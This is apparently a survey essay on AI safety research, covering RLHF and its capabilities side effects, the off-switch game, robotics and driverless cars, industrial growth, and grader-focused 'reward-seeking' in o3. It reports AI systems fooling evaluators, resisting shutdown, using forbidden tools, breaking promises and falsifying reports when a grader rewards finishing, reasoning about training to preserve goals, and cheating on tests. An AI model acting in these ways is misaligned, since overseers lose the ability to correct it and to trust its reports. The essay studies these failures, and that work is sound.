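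Whether InstructGPT counts as a capability advance depends on how capability is defined. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training into the RLHF. InstructGPT was a far better product than GPT-3, but by Hendrycks and Mazeika's measure of general capability, it had almost no capabilities externality.

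ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, early that year. It offered ChatGPT free, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the app had 100 million monthly users by January. They could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

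### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who had led some of this work, defended it soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected basic versions of this approach to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving.

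But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements would be too expensive to work at all, so they had little interest in these deeper problems. He thought someone had to build the basic solution before anyone could see how it failed. A warning that RLHF won't fix some speculative problem persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem.

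Later proposals also reuse components of RLHF. Debate between AI systems depends on learning a reward from a scarce and expensive judge, as does recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help evaluate other AI systems. Researchers would have had to get RLHF working before pursuing either proposal. Christiano added that if the safety community avoided everything useful, it would have little engineering experience when it needed some.

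As for the harm, he guessed he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days off the arrival of powerful AI (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He thought trying to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want was like making taxes more painful so that voters would oppose new ones.

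### The supervised alternative

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered its only substantial difference from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

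Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only used supervised tuning on good conversations. He thought the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become but would have found out sooner or later. He compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and considered the difference modest. Other commenters warned that the two might also differ in their training data.

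In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 study, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, which suggests that the difference was more than modest. But InstructGPT had learned from tens of thousands of extra rankings, and the experiment doesn't show how well a supervised model would have done if the same money had been spent on better demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to make that comparison but couldn't afford to.

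Other supervised methods could do well on narrow tasks. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people commented on 100 summaries, a model revised the summaries in response, and the researchers then trained on the best revisions. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's. This somewhat supports Christiano, although the researchers had tuned their model for summaries, while InstructGPT was a general-purpose model.

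John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, thought repeated rounds of supervised tuning could have come close to it, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an automatic summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Habryka's better argument was that a company may tolerate a slightly less helpful chatbot, but not one that insults its customers. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, he took it as a demonstration of what supervised tuning alone produces, and called the result economically unviable. However, he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had done the supervised tuning badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. In Ouyang and colleagues' toxicity tests, the supervised model was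 the least toxic, though raters also liked it least. RLHF probably made chatbots easier to sell, but the case that they were unsellable without it is weak.

The two also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would probably have developed it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had told him the work would speed up AI. Habryka wanted to see independent companies building RLHF before he would believe it was inevitable. At the time, Anthropic was the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

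### Turning billions of dollars into weeks

At first Christiano found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. But Habryka turned out to be counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google. Ten billion is only 2–5% of that, and Christiano was happy to accept it. Another commenter thought large companies could spend only about $50 billion on AI that year, which would make ChatGPT's share far bigger.

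Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated a delay of 8–16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into general-purpose AI than most investment does, and he saw some chance that the race between companies would matter enormously.

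These estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF is responsible for only part of it. Habryka put that part at half or more. Someone who thinks supervised tuning would have worked nearly as well might say 10%.

| Estimate of ChatGPT's effect | If RLHF's share is 10% | If RLHF's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | 1–3 days | 4–14 days |
| 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | 6–11 days | 4–8 weeks |

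If OpenAI would soon have developed RLHF anyway for commercial reasons, all of these figures should be lower. Christiano's "few days" is therefore consistent with his other beliefs, and even Habryka's numbers imply only a month or two.

How much harm it does to lose a month depends on what people would have done with it. Christiano argued that it did little harm for something like ChatGPT to awaken the public a week earlier, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. That is right if all later events also happened a week earlier, so that the lost week came from the years when few people were working on the problem. But if ChatGPT also sped up later progress, as Habryka believed, some of the lost time comes from just before dangerous systems arrive, when far more people will be working on it.

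Habryka also worried about the number of companies involved. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and expected their race to make regulation harder. One commenter thought it might instead make regulation easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and startling products might make the public want regulation. An estimate measured in weeks does not account for either effect.

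### Whether RLHF hides problems

Another objection is that RLHF trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad to raters. Because some bad behavior looks fine to them, the training could remove the visible symptoms of a problem without fixing it, giving developers a false sense of security.

Training on human feedback can reward behavior that raters like but developers did not intend. In a 2019 study by Ziegler et al., raters approved of summaries that copied sentences from the source text. A simulated robot hand once fooled its human evaluator by only appearing to grasp an object. ChatGPT's early wordiness came partly from trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. In 2025, thumbs-up ratings from users helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

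RLHF can also leave dangerous knowledge in a model. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, describes a model that has learned not to explain how to write a computer virus. The model still contains the instructions, but training has made them hard to elicit.

Christiano accepted that some model behavior looks fine but is bad, but he doubted that avoiding RLHF would help. He argued that researchers can still study models trained without it. They can also have weak evaluators train a model and stronger ones check the result, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its evaluators. He also did not think that visible problems force anyone to find deep solutions. In his view, without RLHF, companies would have covered up the same problems with cruder methods or turned to RLHF later.

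His reply is convincing for researchers inside AI companies, who can compare a model before and after training. It is less reassuring for customers, journalists and regulators, who usually see only the finished product and may judge its danger by how politely it behaves. His reply also depends on having a stronger evaluator. Human raters could read a short summary and tell that it was bad, which is how Stiennon and colleagues discovered that their reward model had gone wrong. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF would not scale because it assumes that people can tell which of two responses is better.

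Some commenters raised a different worry, that RLHF makes models act more like agents with goals of their own. They cited research at Anthropic in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. One of them pointed out that large models without RLHF made similar statements in the same research, so RLHF can't be the only cause. Christiano suspected that equally useful models would be about equally dangerous however they were trained, but he said the question needed experiments.

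### Rewards checked by programs

Developers have since simplified RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, the first of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO relies on the formula for the ideal policy given earlier. If that policy, *π*, gives responses in proportion to *ρ* × exp(*r*/*β*), then the reward equals *β* log(*π*/*ρ*) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* depends only on how much training has raised the probability of *A* relative to that of *B*. DPO adjusts the language model directly until these preference probabilities fit the raters' choices.

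People no longer supply all the rewards. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes a sequence in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and fluency, supervised tuning teaches it to answer questions, and preference tuning improves its responses as a whole. Developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. The program might compare the model's final number with the correct one for a mathematics problem, or run the model's code against a set of tests.

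In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times and the program scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below, so training makes the reasoning in the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in the reasoning stage because the model being trained can exploit their mistakes, but still used them later to make R1 helpful and harmless.

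When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model sometimes stated falsehoods partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides one for tasks where a program can recognise a right answer. But that program is a hand-written reward, and a model can score well on it without doing what its designers intended, which is the weakness that led Christiano and colleagues to replace hand-written rewards with human feedback in 2017. For example, a model can pass a set of tests by writing code that works only for those tests, and some newer models seem to optimise for the score itself.

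RLVR also complicates the dispute over how much RLHF accelerated AI. It uses much the same training loop, with a program in place of the reward model, so engineering that safety researchers did for RLHF may have helped to produce today's reasoning models. That would be a larger side effect than anything Christiano and Habryka discussed in connection with ChatGPT. But researchers were already training language models on automatic scores such as ROUGE in 2015, before RLHF was applied to language models, so the idea of a program-checked reward didn't depend on RLHF. RLHF may still have given researchers earlier experience of making reinforcement learning work on large models.

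Human feedback still matters for qualities that no program can check, such as whether advice is considerate or an apology sounds sincere. A household robot would need rewards both from a program, which could confirm that every plate is in the cupboard, and from its owner, who alone could say whether the robot should have touched personal letters.

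## Robotics and human-robot interaction

Researchers applied reward learning to robotics early because physical tasks are hard to specify and physical mistakes, such as dropping a vase, are harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answer. When DeepMind (2017) announced its joint work with OpenAI on learning from human comparisons, it warned that a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, so the work was also capability research.

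### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older approach that uses behaviour instead of comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse method starts with behaviour, such as recordings of someone loading a dishwasher, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, if every outcome earned zero, any behaviour would be optimal. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, such as that the person is fairly competent.

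The basic method also assumes that the person behaves as if the robot weren't there. But someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher might work more slowly than usual and show it the awkward pan twice. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed in 2016, allows for this by treating the situation as a game in which the human and the robot get the same payoff, based on what the human values. Because the robot can't observe that payoff and has to infer it, both do better when the human teaches and the robot watches and asks questions.

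### The off-switch game

The same researchers used this idea to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and shutting itself down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which the robot would prefer to leave the switch working.

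In their game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out a cupboard. There is a 0.8 probability that the owner would value the result at +10, and a 0.2 probability that the robot would throw out things she needs, which she would value at −20. She knows which is true, but the robot doesn't.

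- Acting immediately yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the robot in the bad case.

Deferring gains an average of 4 points over acting because the owner prevents a 20% chance of losing 20 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because deferring gives the robot free, reliable information, which can't lower the expected result.

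But the human's decision has to depend on the value of the action. If the robot were shut off at random half the time, waiting would yield only 2, and the robot would do better to act. Uncertainty alone is also not enough, because a robot that can't learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if the average value, here 4, were certain.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table below, a good action is still worth +10 and a bad one −20. The last column assumes the human is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

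| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Human error rate that wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure should therefore ignore a human who errs more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), and a larger *β* makes the choices more random. When *β* is 5, the owner in the first example wrongly blocks 12% of good actions and allows 2% of bad ones, and deferring is still worth 7.0. When *β* is 20, she blocks 38% of good actions and allows 27% of bad ones, and deferring is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

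They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Gain from deferring = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × P(correction)

Here *π*′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is any case where the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human doesn't overrule it at random, and it grows with both the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human did overrule it at random.

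Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a badly mistaken robot could treat a competent adult like the toddler. Suppose the robot in the cupboard example is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure, and its owner errs 5% of the time. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the correct 80%, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4.

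Better reward learning may not make robots safer, because a robot that knows its owner well has less to gain from asking. That does no harm if the robot's confidence is justified. A company could try to keep its robots deliberately unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Customers would notice that loss every day but might never see the benefit of a working off switch.

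The off-switch game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, the robot might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Later researchers have refined the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the action's value as a random draw by "Nature", a standard device for games in which players have different information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds limits on the players' rationality. Neither changes the main lesson for designers, that a robot has less reason to let people stop it if it is sure what they want and knows they make mistakes.

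### The hand that seemed to grasp

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth, but real evaluators often have to judge by appearances. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes one of the 2017 experiments on human feedback, in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. People watching the video approved of the movement, so training reinforced it. Nothing suggests that the hand planned to deceive them.

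The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. *When your AIs deceive you* uses the same example to discuss what goes wrong when people judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing all of it. Adding such lines works only when someone already knows what the evaluators are missing.

The robot hand is a good example of a safety lesson from a capability project. The immediate goal was to train robots and game-playing agents without a reward formula, and nobody would have seen this failure without running the method. But many of the people who developed the method were worried about AI risk, so the episode doesn't show that ordinary robotics companies would have drawn the same lesson. A company selling robot arms would have noticed that the object was still on the table, but it would have had less reason to ask what happens when a more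 capable system hides something that nobody checks later.

### Critch's case for human-robot interaction

Human-robot interaction studies how people and machines, usually physical robots, can work together. Critch gave the field 6/10 for helpfulness to existential safety and gave preference learning 1/10. The difference looks odd at first, because a robot that works well with people has to learn what they want.

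Critch cared less about the field's results than about its effect on researchers. People who work with robots and human subjects have to think often about real people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. For that reason alone, he thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers moved into the field. He put the chance of this shift above 1% if, say, 100 more researchers made it their goal, and added that commercial incentives might eventually support it.

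Critch scored the field 7/10 for educational value. A robot can move in so many ways, through so many possible situations, that the people around it can't consciously keep track of them all. He thought humanity as a whole would be in the same position with future AI technology, and that many AI researchers outside robotics mostly did not see the difficulty.

Critch's main worry was deception. Knowledge of how people respond to robots can help someone design a robot that misleads them, and he had seen research aimed at that. He recommended the field anyway because he didn't expect his readers to join that part of it. But his readers can't control who uses their results. Suppose researchers discover that owners trust a robot more if it pauses before moving their medicine. An honest company will make the robot check the label during the pause, but a less honest one can skip the check and still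 gain the owners' trust.

The 6/10 therefore depends heavily on researchers' habits of mind, which are hard to measure. Critch gave no evidence that roboticists think more carefully about humanity's future than other AI researchers do. If companies hire thousands of people to make household robots more appealing, the field could grow a lot without spreading the habits he valued.

### What driverless cars show about accidents

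Driverless cars offer the best evidence on whether commercial development makes robots safer in the ordinary sense of having fewer accidents. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, has strong financial reasons to avoid crashes.

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer. That implies only about three such crashes, so three more would have lowered the reduction to about 90%.

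The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, independently checked Waymo's crash record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a fair comparison is difficult because human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, while until 2025 federal rules required driverless-car companies to report even minor ones. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

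Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The check was not fully independent, because companies don't have to disclose their mileage and IIHS relied on what Waymo supplied. *Rise of the machines*, the full study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often.

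Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

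Waymo had paused freeway service earlier, after similar incidents in May. It made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo's crash statistics can't be used to determine how dangerous this was, since an earlier version of its data page used human benchmarks for surface streets only. Sataua also quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may not reflect the current system.

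The record supports the commercial-incentive argument for common types of accidents, because a company with millions of miles of data can find common mistakes and correct them. The argument is weaker for unusual situations such as a moving police roadblock, where Waymo's first round of fixes was not enough and a regulator had to intervene. Regulation probably also explains some of the good record. IIHS notes that companies report their crashes more fully than private drivers do, partly because breaking the reporting rules would be bad for business. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* add stricter readiness criteria, wider data reporting and new enforcement tools.

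None of this measures existential safety. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or about one per 780,000 miles. If each mile counts as one operation, that is nearly six nines of reliability, close to the level Critch wanted for a million consequential operations. But researchers could measure that rate only by letting crashes happen and counting them, which they can't do for failures that end in extinction.

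### What robots can do now

Driving is unusual because companies have spent many years on that one task. General-purpose robots are less reliable, but they have improved quickly with the methods behind language models. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes language models that run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. For fine movements, developers record people operating machines by remote control and train models on the recordings. Robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

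This kind of training is similar to the supervised tuning of chatbots. The robot imitates good examples without a reward function, so it can become useful before anyone has solved reward learning. A learned reward becomes more important when the robot practises by itself and needs feedback on which attempts went well. The lesson of the robot hand then applies again, especially if the judge is another AI model with input from only one camera.

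A robot that takes its high-level instructions from a language model may share the model's weaknesses. In PropensityBench, models almost always recognised that a tool was forbidden, yet many used it under pressure. A household robot could likewise say, when asked, that it shouldn't move an elderly person's walking frame, and then move it anyway because it is behind with the cleaning. Tests that only ask the robot questions would miss this.

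### Robots that replace human labour

Robotics could raise existential risk by ending AI systems' dependence on people. At present, even a very intelligent AI system needs people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and repair cables. If such a system escaped human control, it would endanger itself by killing those people, and they could refuse to work for it. Robots that could do all this work would remove that protection.

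Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that such robots would follow soon after AGI. An AI system that can do every remote job could also operate machinery, and he thinks hardware has not been the main obstacle for decades. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. The machines would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

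To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, Binder used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because there would be nobody to staff many more factories. If factories could make their own workers, the economy could reinvest far more. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, without any new technology. It would still double in well under two years allowing for construction delays, and in about 20 months if people consumed half the output.

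Growth would start more slowly because there are few suitable robots today. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses three phases: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines manufacture things with atomic precision. They consider the case for an economy that doubles every week, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

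Industrial growth matters for security because factories can make weapons. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and that an automated economy could build and operate weapons with very few people. Governments that no longer needed citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. A small group, or an AI system, could then hold power with little cooperation from others. If that power became permanent, the result could fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

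Some of this technology already has both civilian and military uses. CBT News, a car-industry outlet, reported in October 2026 that GM Defense had shown the US Army a concept for an unmanned version of a Chevrolet pickup truck that can carry up to 8,000 pounds. An unmanned supply truck is much less than an automated army, but it could replace drivers an army now has to recruit.

### Whether physical limits would stop it

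Many economists expect nothing like this. Binder mentions a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate that AI would add only about 1% to US GDP over a decade, but objects that it more or less assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023. Sceptics can also point out that robots have spread slowly so far, with the number in use growing about 12% a year and doubling roughly every six years. But engineers had to program each movement of most of those robots in advance, so past growth may be a poor guide to how fast robots that can learn a job will spread.

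Shortages are a more direct objection. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and raw materials cost more to extract as the best deposits run out. Binder's figure of a yearly doubling ignores this depletion, but he argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years.

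Robots may also never master certain tasks. Binder thinks that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people doing the other 19 could switch to that one. This is too optimistic if the remaining task takes years of training or has to happen in a particular place. A shortage of experienced chip-factory technicians, for example, could hold up production long before the economy had grown 20-fold.

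Even the sceptical estimates allow for a lot of growth. A commenter on Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes an Epoch AI estimate that very rapid growth might continue for about 1.5 orders of magnitude before hitting bottlenecks. The figure comes from how much the economy grew between the agricultural revolution and when population growth became the limit. The commenter thought this was weaker evidence than a study of particular bottlenecks, and that Epoch itself expected more growth. But 1.5 orders of magnitude is about a 30-fold increase, or five doublings, which would be more than enough to upset the military balance if one country got there first. Physical limits therefore matter more for the speed and final size of an industrial explosion than for whether it would be dangerous.

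The stronger reason for doubt is that the argument depends on AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. If Binder is right that such AI is the missing ingredient, today's robotics research has only a small effect on when the explosion begins. It could have a larger effect on the first few years, when robots are scarce and people's labour still gives them bargaining power. If robot production doubles every year, a world that starts with four times as many robots reaches any given number two years sooner.

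Some kinds of robotics contribute much more to that head start than others. Binder's automated economy consists mostly of industrial machines such as factory arms, excavators and cranes, and he thinks its growth rate doesn't depend on whether robots can replace babysitters. Teaching a household robot to leave its owner's letters alone should therefore add little to the danger, unless it increases sales so much that manufacturers build much larger factories for motors, batteries and hands. Research on robots that build and repair other robots would add much more, even if the robots it produces never had an accident.

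## Which capability advances raise risk

Robots that build other robots are probably more dangerous than robots that tidy kitchens, though both are advances in robotics. Advances in software also differ in how dangerous they are, and a correlation between overall capability and safety scores hides these differences. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that the same skill can have good and bad uses. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them.

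| Advance | Failure it makes less likely | Failure it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| General competence | Careless errors and misunderstood instructions | Effective pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Long-running autonomous action | Work that stalls when nobody is there to help | Harm that builds up before anyone looks |
| Awareness of being tested | Treating a drill as a real emergency | Good behaviour only during tests |
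| Persuasion | People ignoring sound advice | Manipulation of users or overseers |
| Automated AI research | Safety methods that arrive too late | Progress too fast for anyone to check |
| Finding software flaws | Flaws that stay unrepaired for years | Cheap break-ins, including escapes from test systems |

### Fewer mistakes, larger consequences

Greater competence prevents many ordinary accidents. A household robot with a good grasp of language won't interpret "clear the table" as an instruction to throw away the letters, and one that can predict the effects of its actions won't stack glasses on a wobbly shelf. If most catastrophes would come from errors like these, making AI more competent would be one of the best ways to make it safer.

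But a system can understand an instruction without following it. In PropensityBench, models could almost always identify the forbidden tool and often used it anyway. A model's behavior depends partly on what its training rewarded. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions rarely express human goals accurately and often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means to something else.

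A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how reinforcement learning (RL) shapes models, imagined an AI system built to improve its owner's health. Its reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, which are means to health. A weak system with this reward can do little more than suggest a walk, while a very powerful one could score higher by forcing its owner to exercise forever and preventing anyone from switching it off. The reward function is equally flawed in both, but only the powerful system can do much harm with it.

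A more competent AI system makes fewer mistakes but does more damage if its goals are wrong. Wrong goals probably matter more for existential risk, because people can usually correct a mistake, but a competent system with a wrong goal has a reason to stop them from correcting that goal.

### Autonomy, test awareness, persuasion and AI research

An agent that works alone for days has many more chances to do something harmful before anyone checks. Suppose an old model makes a serious error once every 1,000 steps, and a new model makes one every 10,000. If the owner responds by giving the new model jobs of 1,000 steps instead of ten, the chance of at least one serious error per job rises from 1% to about 10%, even though the new model is ten times as reliable at each step. The owner could avoid this by checking the work more often, but would lose some of the time that the agent was supposed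 to save.

Awareness of being tested has fewer benefits for users. It might stop a robot from calling the fire brigade during a drill, but it also makes tests less informative, including tests of every other ability in the table. Developers can't easily leave it out, because a model that reasons well about its situation can often work out that it is being tested. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 went further and occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely after training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

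The same persuasive ability that helps a doctor's assistant convince a patient to take medicine can help a dishonest system convince an engineer to leave it running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests how well language models persuade other language models, which matters because developers increasingly use one model to supervise another. Evidence that models can change opinions in a conversation falls far short of showing that one could escape human control through persuasion, so the case for this danger rests more on argument than on observation.

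The same assessment treats uncontrolled AI research as a separate danger. Automated research could also produce safety methods, but it gives people less time to check each new system. If it compressed a year of progress into two months, three years' worth of progress would occur during a six-month safety review of a new model. The model might be obsolete by then, and its successors might have inherited any fault the review found.

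### When training rewards the outcome

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made models much better at programming and mathematics. It may also teach them to work out what the grader (the process that scores their answers) will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model uses particular tricks, such as editing the tests that check a program. A model might learn one trick without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model might use no tricks when honest work scores well.

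Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helpful work, a model aiming to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one aiming to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

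They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewarded double marks and users preferred single ones. A second copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents showed how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The measure is

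Grader gap = *R*(grader wants double, users want single) − *R*(grader wants single, users want double)

where *R* is the share of programs with double marks. If the first copy used them in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents must give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. In early experiments, the documents described only one preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

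The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results from 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these opposing preferences against each other instead of against the grader's.

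A second experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the others had learned the opposite. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
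|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It kept its word because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is reassuring only while the model believes a grader is checking. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a test where models could falsify regulatory reports.

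Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had trained until they learned to cheat on programming tasks. In one coding-style test, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another.

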